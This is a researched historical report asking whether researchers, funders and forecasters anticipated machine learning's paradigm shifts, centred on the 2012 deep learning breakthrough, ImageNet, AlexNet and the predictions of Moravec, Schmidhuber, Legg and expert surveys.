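# Did experts foresee the major shifts in machine learning?

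## What counts as a shift, a prediction and a signal

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The method behind most leading work in the field has changed four times since 2012: to deep neural networks, to large language models based on a design called the transformer, to chat assistants trained on people's preferences, and to models that reason at length before they answer. Whether researchers, funders and forecasters saw these changes coming matters to people who study how to keep AI from causing serious harm. They experiment on the systems they have, and the value of what they learn depends on how closely later systems resemble those.

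In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind list five assumptions behind their safety plan. The first is that developers will keep building the most advanced systems within the current paradigm. If progress within it stalled, they reason, much of their work would no longer be relevant, but most of the danger would go too. If a new approach replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to rethink from the start. They consider this unlikely because the current approach has the money and the trained people, its continuing success discourages investment in rivals, and no rival shows comparable progress. A defender of the leading methods of 2005 could have given much the same reasons, though those methods had far less money behind them.

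### Networks, training, benchmarks and compute

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them. A unit multiplies each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, and outputs $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where $f$ is a fixed function and $b$ is a constant learned along with the weights. To find good weights, developers start with random ones, feed in an example and measure the error with a loss function $L$, which is larger the further the output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. A single step improves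 the model very little. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that the model becomes accurate because the process repeats over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples.

Deep learning means training networks with many layers to learn useful features from the data, so that nobody has to design them. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives the example of a medical scan. Before deep learning, someone had to translate the image into terms such as "inflammation" before a program could use it. A deep network takes in the raw image. Its early layers learn to pick out lines and colours, and later layers combine these into larger parts.

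A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Senior scientists interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) said that language researchers once judged each other's work by watching demonstrations. Benchmarks took over around the turn of the century. The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images with a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. Benchmarks leave a dated record of scores, which helps in writing a history like this one, but the choice of benchmark is not neutral. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that deep networks do best with plenty of data and computing power, and that as they became popular, the field shifted towards testing methods under those conditions. A critic who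 found networks unimpressive on the small data sets of 2005 may therefore have been right about how they performed on the tests used then.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Dotan and Milli reproduce OpenAI figures in which the compute used for landmark systems doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, or more than tenfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite a later estimate of roughly fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, which is about a thousandfold every five years.

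The four shifts and their usual dates are:

- 2012, deep learning. A deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.
- 2017 to 2020, transformers and large-scale pretraining. Google researchers proposed the transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence in parallel by means of a mechanism called attention. Developers then pretrained transformers on huge bodies of text, usually by having them predict the next piece of it.
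- 2022, assistants. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, and released ChatGPT in November.
- 2024, reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 worked through a problem at length before answering, so that more computation at the time of use gave better answers.

The researcher Jack Morris names the same four in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). Scott Alexander's list, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), is similar but puts modern deep learning at 2010. The two-year difference matters little in a timeline, but it affects lead time, the interval between a signal becoming visible and the field generally accepting the shift. If deep learning had already arrived in 2010, a striking result from 2011 came too late to be an early signal of it.

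### How far Kuhn's word fits

"Paradigm", in this sense, comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that a mature science spends most of its time on "normal science", in which researchers use shared theories, instruments and values to solve puzzles. They ignore results that do not fit, or explain them away. When enough serious anomalies accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field may adopt a rival. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the whole set of shared commitments and also, more narrowly, for an exemplar, an admired solution that later researchers copy. A new paradigm has to solve most of the anomalies and keep nearly all of the old one's ability to solve quantitative problems, but the field may lose some explanations it used to have, which philosophers call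 "Kuhn-loss".

Some of this describes machine learning well. Dotan and Milli argue that AlexNet's win served as an exemplar because researchers took it as evidence that deep networks would succeed on many other problems. Many of the 26 language researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed spoke of "paradigm shifts" every few years and described something close to normal science in between. After a key paper, many researchers apply the new method to every available task. When the easy results run out, they turn to the method's flaws until something new comes along.

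The fit is loose in other places. Kuhn was writing about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry, as an introduction from Routledge points out, and Dotan and Milli note that a type of model is not a theory and does not consist of hypotheses. The larger difference is continuity. A reasoning model of 2024 is still a transformer, which is a deep neural network, and its developers still pretrain it on text. Alexander pictures the methods as an evolutionary tree, with today's chatbots sharing a recent common ancestor. Dhar's table of AI paradigms, which runs from expert systems to pretrained models, has a plus sign at each step to show that the new sources of knowledge come on top of the old ones. There was little Kuhn-loss in the later shifts, at least in what the systems could do. (The people are another matter: one interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who left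 the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.)

The number of shifts depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. All four shifts fit within that definition, so by it the paradigm has not changed since 2012. This report uses a narrower definition, in which a paradigm shift is a change, within a few years, in the method that most leading work in machine learning builds on. This leaves some cases unclear. The interviewees disagreed about whether prompting (steering a finished model with written instructions) was a separate shift, and about whether making models bigger was exploration or just more of the same.

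### Four questions in one

A forecaster could have foreseen at least four things about a shift: which approach would win (direction), why it would work (mechanism), when it would happen (timing) and what it would change (consequence).

A forecast can be right about the direction of a shift but wrong about its cause, timing and main result. Here is an invented example from 2008: "Neural networks will beat every other method at recognising images. This will happen once neuroscientists discover the brain's learning rule and engineers copy it, probably around 2030, and the main result will be better photo albums." The forecaster would seem prescient in hindsight. But a funder who acted on the advice would have paid for neuroscience on a twenty-year schedule, and people worried about the effects of AI would have learned nothing from it.

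A real wager from 1995 separates the questions in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described it in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding of why big neural networks worked well on large data sets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called the support vector machine, bet that they would not, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks at all. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik the second. In Hinton's view, both had mistaken the obstacle, which was the practical one of slow computers and small data sets. Jackel was right about the field's direction, but he lost because he had bet on a theoretical advance by a fixed date.

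### Three traps in judging the record

Anyone who knows which method won can go back and find its ancestors. Morris argues that the mechanisms behind all four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, and expects the next one to be an old idea resurfacing too. That may be so, but many other ideas from the 1990s went nowhere, and without a count of those, the fact that an idea already existed has very little predictive value. Hindsight also distorts the explanation of failures. Hinton said in the lecture that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and the labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Only someone who knows the scale at which neural networks began to win can give those figures. In 1995 the networks' poor results looked the same as those of a method that would never work. Researchers had decent reasons to switch to support vector machines, which took less expertise,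 gave repeatable results and had a better theory.

Looking only at the people who turned out to be right is just as misleading. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, use a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because people who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions.

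In a made-up example, ten new methods appear and one of them takes over. An enthusiast gives each method a 90% chance of doing so, and a sceptic gives each 10%. Afterwards the enthusiast can point to a bold, correct prediction that the sceptic missed. The Brier score takes all ten predictions into account by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The enthusiast gets $(0.1^2 + 9 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.73$ and the sceptic $(0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2)/10 = 0.09$. Someone like Hinton, who backed a single approach for decades, is harder to judge because there is only one bet and so nothing to average. The useful comparison in that case is with equally able people who spent those decades on something else.

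The third trap is relying on memoirs. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes Hinton as saying that in the lean years of the 1990s he, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun "all knew" that neural networks "were ultimately going to be the answer". They may have, but he said so after neural networks had succeeded and gave no probability or date, and belief can waver more than people later remember. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton recalled that he and two colleagues tried backpropagation in 1981, got a poor result on their first problem and dropped it until 1985. Later accounts can also get simple facts wrong. Writing in 2025, Morris dates the first proposal of RLHF, "to my knowledge", to a 2022 paper, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017.

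### Evidence from before the event

Hindsight was a problem for the interviews that Gururaja and colleagues held between November 2022 and May 2023, because ChatGPT was then changing how people saw the field's past. As a check, they counted citations and technical terms in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's published papers, since hindsight can't alter published text.

We can look for signals in dated papers, survey answers, grant calls, wagers and scored forecasts. A signal is something observable before a shift that could have raised the odds people gave it. A signal or prediction with no shift after it is a false alarm. Each kind of record has a weakness. A dated paper proves that somebody had a result, but it is little evidence of how many people believed it. Surveys reach researchers who never publish predictions, but the answers can depend on how the question is worded. A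 grant call shows what an institution was willing to fund, which I would trust over talk if the institution's motives were always clear, but they seldom are.

Wagers and scored forecasts are the strictest predictions, since they force people to commit to a date and keep failed predictions on record along with successful ones. They still depend on what their terms mean. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, examined 7,650 papers from ten language-processing conferences and found that the share mentioning language models rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% in late 2023. The models that authors meant by the phrase also changed over those years, so a 2020 forecast about "language models" may concern rather different models from a 2023 forecast.

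A current bet has a related difficulty, because someone could win it without having foreseen a major shift. Two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet, has shown a 64% chance that it will. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a group of sixteen forecasters put nearly the same proposition at 90%. The proposition covers direction and timing, but only for network design. It does not cover the shift to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 without displacing the transformer. One Manifold trader gave up a "no" position after concluding that research would mostly leave network designs alone and work on better training by reinforcement learning. The market had no way to reward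 the second part of that view, which concerned the shift then under way.

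## Deep learning: the results that existed before 2012

The ImageNet contest tested whether a program could name the object in a photograph. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs with labels from 1,000 categories, then submitted labels for new photographs whose answers the organisers kept secret. A photograph may show several things but had only one official label, so a program could make five guesses, and the organisers counted an error only when all five were wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give these error rates for entries that used only the supplied training data:

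| Year | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners (support vector machine) | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe (support vector machine) | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (deep network) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (deep networks) | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Extending the trend in the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011 gives about 23% for 2012. The Toronto network, AlexNet, got 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. Comparisons between years are rough, because the organisers changed 321 of the categories after 2010 and another 90 in 2012. But the Xerox team entered again in 2012 and got 27.1%, and less than one percentage point separated second place from fourth, so the older methods seem to have levelled off. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and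 Hinton, 2012) also reports a comparison on identical photographs. On the 2010 test set, the network got 17.0% wrong, against 25.7% for the best published rival.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the building of ImageNet, had begun to doubt the project by then. In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, she writes that after two years of small gains "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost". But nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, so the slow progress of those years was evidence about support vector machines and gave forecasters no information about how well a deep network would do.

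### An old design at a new scale

People designed a program that turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, which recorded such things as the directions of edges in each small patch. Each support vector machine took these lists as input, rather than the raw photographs, and learned a boundary between the lists for one category and the lists for the rest, with the widest possible gap on either side.

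AlexNet was a convolutional network, a kind of deep network in which each early unit takes input from a small patch of the image and units at different positions share the same weights. A detector for a diagonal edge therefore works wherever the edge appears, and the network needs far fewer weights than it has connections. In *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, a set of slides from 2013, LeCun pointed out that the rival systems had much the same structure. Both kinds of system filtered the image, pooled neighbouring results, filtered and pooled again, and ended with a classifier. The main difference was that people had chosen the first filters in the rival systems, while convolutional networks learned theirs in training.

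AlexNet's design was more than twenty years old. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's 1998 network for reading handwritten characters had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet took in colour images 224 pixels square, compared with 32 pixels square for the older network. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, and each training run took five to six days.

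According to LeCun's slides, Hinton told a conference in December 2012 that the AlexNet team had used "all the tricks Yann came up with in the last 20 years", plus one new one called dropout. This description is generous to LeCun and leaves out some of what made the network's scale possible. The units in AlexNet output $\max(0, x)$, whereas older networks used a smooth curve that flattens at both ends. In a test on a smaller network, this change cut the number of training steps by a factor of six, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

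A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training photographs and fail on new ones. A label from 1,000 categories carries about $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supplied only about 12 million bits for setting those weights. Dropout reduces the risk of memorisation by switching off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. The team also trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs.

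Averaging several networks improved the score, but a single network, with an error of 18.2%, would still have won by eight percentage points. The paper also predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on such cards.) The winning error fell to 11.7% the next year and 6.7% the year after, though better network designs contributed as well as hardware.

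### What an outsider could have found

The public record of the revival begins in 2006, when Hinton and colleagues introduced the deep belief network. They first trained a single layer to model the data without labels, then trained a second layer on the output of the first, and so on. Afterwards they could add labels and adjust the whole network by backpropagation. This looked important because many researchers believed that a deep network was too hard to train from random starting weights, as Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled in a 2017 prologue to their paper. Pretraining the layers one by one gave the network better starting weights.

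In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech on Nvidia chips. Understanding AI, citing a magazine profile, reports that Hinton later said the quality of the results surprised him and that he told a thousand machine learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. The exact words are a recollection, but he gave the advice publicly, and someone in the audience could have acted on it. Speech recognition switched to deep networks before computer vision did. LeCun's slides put the switch at 2010 and the end of the previous standard design, which dated from the early 1990s, at 2011. By 2013 Microsoft and Google both had speech products that ran on deep networks.

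Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, was getting results with simpler methods. In March 2010 it published *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, on the standard digit benchmark, MNIST. The group used plain backpropagation, without convolution or pretraining, on graphics cards that trained big networks more than 40 times faster than ordinary processors. The best network misread 0.35% of the digits. A year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks. The last substantial improvement by anyone outside the group, to 0.4%, was seven years old.

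Those percentages correspond to 40, 35 and 31 mistakes in 10,000 digits. A sceptic could have accepted all these results without changing position, since networks had been good at digits for years. In the 1990s LeCun's system at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States, but researchers then failed to get similar networks to work on larger images. Another record on digits was likely whether or not networks were about to succeed on photographs.

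The results from 2011 were harder to dismiss. Schmidhuber's group and LeCun's group at New York University both did well with convolutional networks in a competition to recognise German traffic signs. LeCun's slides report that a simple convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy on that benchmark. The signs appear in real photographs, in bad light and at odd angles, but they come in a small number of standard designs. The slides also list records from 2011 in reading house numbers from street photographs and recognising human actions in film clips. LeCun compiled this list after the shift, as an advocate, and it contains only successes. The 2011 work was also linked quite directly to AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network, which was split across two graphics cards, was somewhat similar in arrangement to one that Cireşan's team had described in 2011.

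The speech results probably deserved the most weight, because a deep network had displaced a method that had been standard for about two decades, on a problem that has little to do with pictures. At the end of 2011, an outsider who considered the speech and traffic-sign results together had good reason to think that the approach was general and worth trying on the largest labelled collection of photographs in existence.

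Choosing which version of the approach to back would have been harder. Deep belief networks suggested that the approach needed pretraining without labels, while the digit results suggested that enough computation made pretraining unnecessary. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out "to simplify our experiments" but still expected it to help. In June 2012, according to a tenth-anniversary article in VentureBeat, Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processors until it could recognise cats in YouTube videos. Four months later AlexNet, which had nearly as many connections (832 million), won the contest after training on two gaming cards. Someone who read about Google's network that summer could easily have concluded that progress now required a data centre.

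Computer vision researchers accepted deep learning soon after that. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. If general acceptance dates from then, it came about four years after the 2009 speech work, three and a half years after the March 2010 digit paper, and two years after the traffic-sign results.

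### Data, chips and networks from separate projects

AlexNet depended on a network design, a large labelled data set and cheap parallel computing. The people who supplied these were mostly working on other problems.

Li observed that vision programs of all kinds did better with more varied training images. As a doctoral student she had built a data set of 9,000 images in 101 categories. When she started at Princeton in January 2007, she wanted to cover every kind of object a person can recognise, which one vision scientist had estimated at 30,000. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things. Her group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to find and label the images. The group cut this to two years by using Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had opened for its own reasons, where people do small tasks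 for small payments.

According to Understanding AI, Li was not thinking about neural networks or GPUs at the time. In her memoir, she describes neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass" and says that most of her colleagues saw them that way too. She was more confident about the past in the 2022 interview with VentureBeat, saying that "we believed scientifically that our hypothesis was right". The two accounts, both given after the event, are compatible if the hypothesis was only that a much larger data set would move computer vision forward. That hypothesis was correct, but it did not specify which method would benefit.

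A graphics chip uses hundreds of small processors to draw many parts of a scene at once. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use those processors for other calculations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking about scientific computing and hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration. He was right that graphics chips had a large market outside games, but he did not have neural networks in mind. Training them turned out to suit the chips very well, because backpropagation consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

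Hinton, LeCun, Schmidhuber and their students did have neural networks in mind, but they had to wait for enough data and computing power. With ImageNet, AlexNet had 50 weights for every training photograph. With Li's earlier data set it would have had more than 6,000, and it would almost certainly have memorised the images. If graphics cards were forty times faster than an ordinary processor, as the Lugano group measured, the same training on an ordinary processor would have taken about seven months. Understanding AI puts the speed-up from the newer cards in the hundreds, which would mean years of training. A team would have had to repeat this for every change to the design.

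All three ingredients were public by the end of 2009. Li had published ImageNet, Hinton's group was training networks with CUDA, and convolutional networks were two decades old. A forecaster who knew about all three could have guessed that they would be combined, but knowing about all three was hard because they came from separate fields, and the people in each had little reason to follow the others. Li and Huang had also made somewhat safer bets than the network researchers, since more data and cheaper computation were likely to be useful to somebody whichever method won.

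### Predictions from hardware trends and learning theory

A few people made predictions with dates. The essayist gwern, who argues that small-scale results hid the promise of neural networks, writes in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that events went much as Schmidhuber and Hans Moravec had predicted. Schmidhuber's and Moravec's original texts only partly support this.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI advances as fast as researchers get faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes $100 \times 10^6 \times 10 = 10^9$ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000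 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about $10^{14}$ instructions a second. Moravec extrapolated from the price of computing since 1900 and expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

In the same paper, Moravec predicted that learning would grow in importance as computers got faster. On slow machines, he wrote, hand-crafted programs worked best, but faster machines could weigh so many possibilities that learning adjusted the settings better than programmers could. His evidence was that programs for reading printed text used hand-built feature detectors at the end of the 1980s, but learned from examples once computers were about ten times faster. He also expected manufacturers to process big training sets on large computers at the factory, then copy the result into many cheaper machines, which is roughly how companies distribute trained models today.

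Moravec's forecast of the direction is impressive but incomplete, because he did not pick neural networks as the form that learning would take. The speech recogniser in the paper's examples stored its knowledge in statistical tables. He predicted the mechanism better than almost anyone. The paper argues that laboratories would not tie up a supercomputer for AI and would have to wait until the computing power became affordable, and in 2012 gaming graphics cards provided it. In the peer commentary, IEET (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this meant that a few researchers with supercomputers could make much faster progress than many with ordinary machines. This was a good question, because an argument from hardware alone cannot show how much progress depends on the number of people trying things out.

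The paper gives no date for the change of method, so one can judge timing only from Moravec's forecasts of human-level machines, and the early ones were poor. In 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that human equivalence might come within about a decade. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, is unusually frank about how his estimates changed. The first ones assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came, and his estimate of the brain's computing power later rose from $10^{12}$ operations a second to $10^{14}$. This hundredfold underestimate matters less than it seems to, because if computing power for a given price doubles every year, as Moravec believed in the late 1990s, it delays the date by less than seven years.

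Schmidhuber's record is more mixed than gwern's remark suggests. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) wrote that the recent progress was in "theoretically optimal" algorithms for prediction, search and decision-making, derived from the mathematics of simplicity and probability. Those algorithms did not produce the breakthrough of 2012. Seven years after *The New AI*, his group took a nearly opposite view in its digit paper, writing that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 each decade and that this "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The group also wrote that its approach held great promise for many other visual tasks. It was right about both direction and mechanism two and a half years ahead, and had working networks as evidence, but it gave no date.

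Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was the only one of the three to give probabilities. In his late-2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) put the most likely date for roughly human-level AI at 2025, the mean at 2028 and the 90% range at 2018 to 2036. He also mentioned a paper in which graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He listed such networks first among four lines of research that might reproduce the cortex's function in a machine within ten years.

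Deep networks did take over within those ten years, although Legg's list was broad enough that it could have proved right in several ways. His post was weaker on how the change would happen. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was now to find the right algorithms. Three years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the memory of their graphics cards and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of their network, which they trained with an algorithm from the 1980s. Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the post that Legg's 90% range of 18 years was too narrow, because other well-informed people disagreed with him. That range does not end for another ten years.

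Legg also thought about consequences, which none of the contest papers discussed. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarised a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people in London that October. On the last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms like deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI, some of them on supercomputers a thousand times faster, with no practical theory of how to make it safe. The scenario relied on neuroscience, which contributed little to AlexNet. Even so, someone in the audience who cared about safety would have learned which family of methods to study three years before the contest.

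## Deep learning: what surveys, reviewers, funders and investors made of it

Legg, Moravec and Schmidhuber wrote down what they expected, but few of their colleagues did. The evidence of what everyone else expected comes from a handful of surveys and from how people reviewed papers, awarded grants, traded shares and chose their next projects.

### Surveys about dates, and one question about methods

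Surveys of AI researchers were rare, and the people who ran them mostly wanted to know when advances would come. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, knew of no expert survey on the arrival of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. The 1972 survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% of whom expected machines as intelligent as a human adult within 20 years. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the field's mistaken early optimism.

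The mood was still pessimistic in 2006, when Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The audience, which included many prominent researchers, voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the votes, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Asked when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 41% of the 123 respondents chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Only 7% expected it within 25 years.

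Hinton's group introduced the deep belief network that same year, but the vote doesn't show what the audience thought of neural networks, because none of the three published questions was about learning methods. The wording was also very demanding, so someone who doubted that a machine could ever enjoy a joke could vote "never" and still expect computers to recognise photographs by 2012. Respondents to two smaller polls were more hopeful. At a 2009 conference, 21 people gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and at another in 2011, 35 people gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Both audiences had come to hear about advanced AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

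Müller and Bostrom did include a question about methods in their own poll, which ran from November 2012 to May 2013. They wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 26 from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The poll introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. Respondents then picked the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to it from a list of 17 options, and they could pick as many as they liked. These were the eight most popular choices, with two others that had long been important in AI:

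| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of the mind) | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large data sets | 35.5% |
| AI with a body | 34.9% |
| A method that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
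| Bayesian nets (models built from probabilities) | 2.6% |

The three ingredients of AlexNet came fourth, fifth and sixth, behind three approaches that start from the study of the mind or brain. Their support was weaker than these ranks suggest, because respondents could tick several of the 17 options. The percentages add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. If people had ticked that many at random, each option would have got about 28%, and neural networks got 39.6%. A third of respondents also thought that an unknown method might be among the biggest contributors, which is a reasonable belief but gives funders little guidance.

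The poll also came too late to count as foresight. The first invitations went out in November 2012, a month after Krizhevsky had presented AlexNet to a packed room at a vision conference in Florence. Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to their list of methods, which they called "an eclectic mix". They included the question partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before giving a date. Some respondents don't seem to have read the question closely. About 30 ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only two said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%.

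The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, and the median among the most-cited authors was 2050. Müller and Bostrom found no link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave. Respondents who favoured neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner or later than those who favoured cognitive science.

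Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson asked experts he met socially how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and a few people at a conference on uncertainty in AI said 5 to 10%. All of them saw roughly no acceleration. In 2013 Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. At a constant pace, a subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would take 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 20% would take 100 years.

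Hanson's question has the advantage that experts know their field's past better than its future. But extrapolating from their answers works only if progress continues at the same speed, so it would miss any shift that made progress faster. The sample was also tiny, and nobody on the 2012 list represented image or speech recognition, the two subfields where the change was happening.

### Reviewers in two neighbouring fields

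Reviewers had to judge particular pieces of work, so their decisions are better evidence than general opinions about the future. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 but did not give it a talk. Li writes in her memoir, as quoted by Understanding AI, that the project was "relegated to a poster session", where authors present a printed summary to people who stop by. A mentor had warned her in 2007 that the trick was "to grow with your field" and not to leap so far ahead of it.

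The reviewers' decision was more reasonable than it now looks. They did accept the paper, though only as a poster, and in 2009 Li could not point to any method that did dramatically better with so many photographs. The data set's value depended on a network that nobody had yet trained.

In 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR and explained why in an angry letter to the organisers, which soon circulated online. He wrote that the reviews were so bad he could not answer them politely, that papers about learned features had always struggled at vision conferences, and that he would stop submitting to those conferences. The paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which used a convolutional network to label every region of a photograph. The system took less than a second per image, faster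 than its competitors. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper the same year, and Farabet and colleagues presented it a few months before AlexNet won.

One angry letter is weak evidence of prejudice, because researchers in every area complain about reviewers. In a survey by ICML (2012), the conference that had just treated LeCun well, an anonymous respondent wrote that papers which are "really novel or define a new area are almost always rejected" there. CVPR had also published some work on neural networks. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists five CVPR papers from 2010 to 2012, mostly about Boltzmann machines and related models, which learn the structure of images without labels.

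Acceptance at machine learning conferences was easier to observe and probably more informative. The programme of ICML (2009) included a workshop on networks that learn features in layers, which Hinton and Bengio helped organise. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), deep learning had been gaining ground at ICML and at NIPS, the other main machine learning conference, before LeCun and Bengio founded ICLR in 2013. They wanted a conference devoted to the subject and a chance to try a more open form of review.

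By 2012 deep learning was respectable within machine learning, but its best-known advocate in computer vision was giving up on vision conferences. A forecaster who asked vision researchers about the future of their field would have heard mostly from people who used the older methods. Researchers in neighboring fields would have been better people to ask, because they had less to lose if those methods failed and had already seen deep networks take over speech recognition.

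### Two funders who had backed networks before

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a programme under Hinton eight years before AlexNet. Accounts of the sum disagree. According to Hinton's own list of grants, CIFAR gave him $10,000 in 2003 to write a proposal and $2.5 million in 2004 to run the programme for five years, then renewed it in 2009 for the same amount (probably in Canadian dollars). That is half a million a year, shared among researchers across Canada and abroad.

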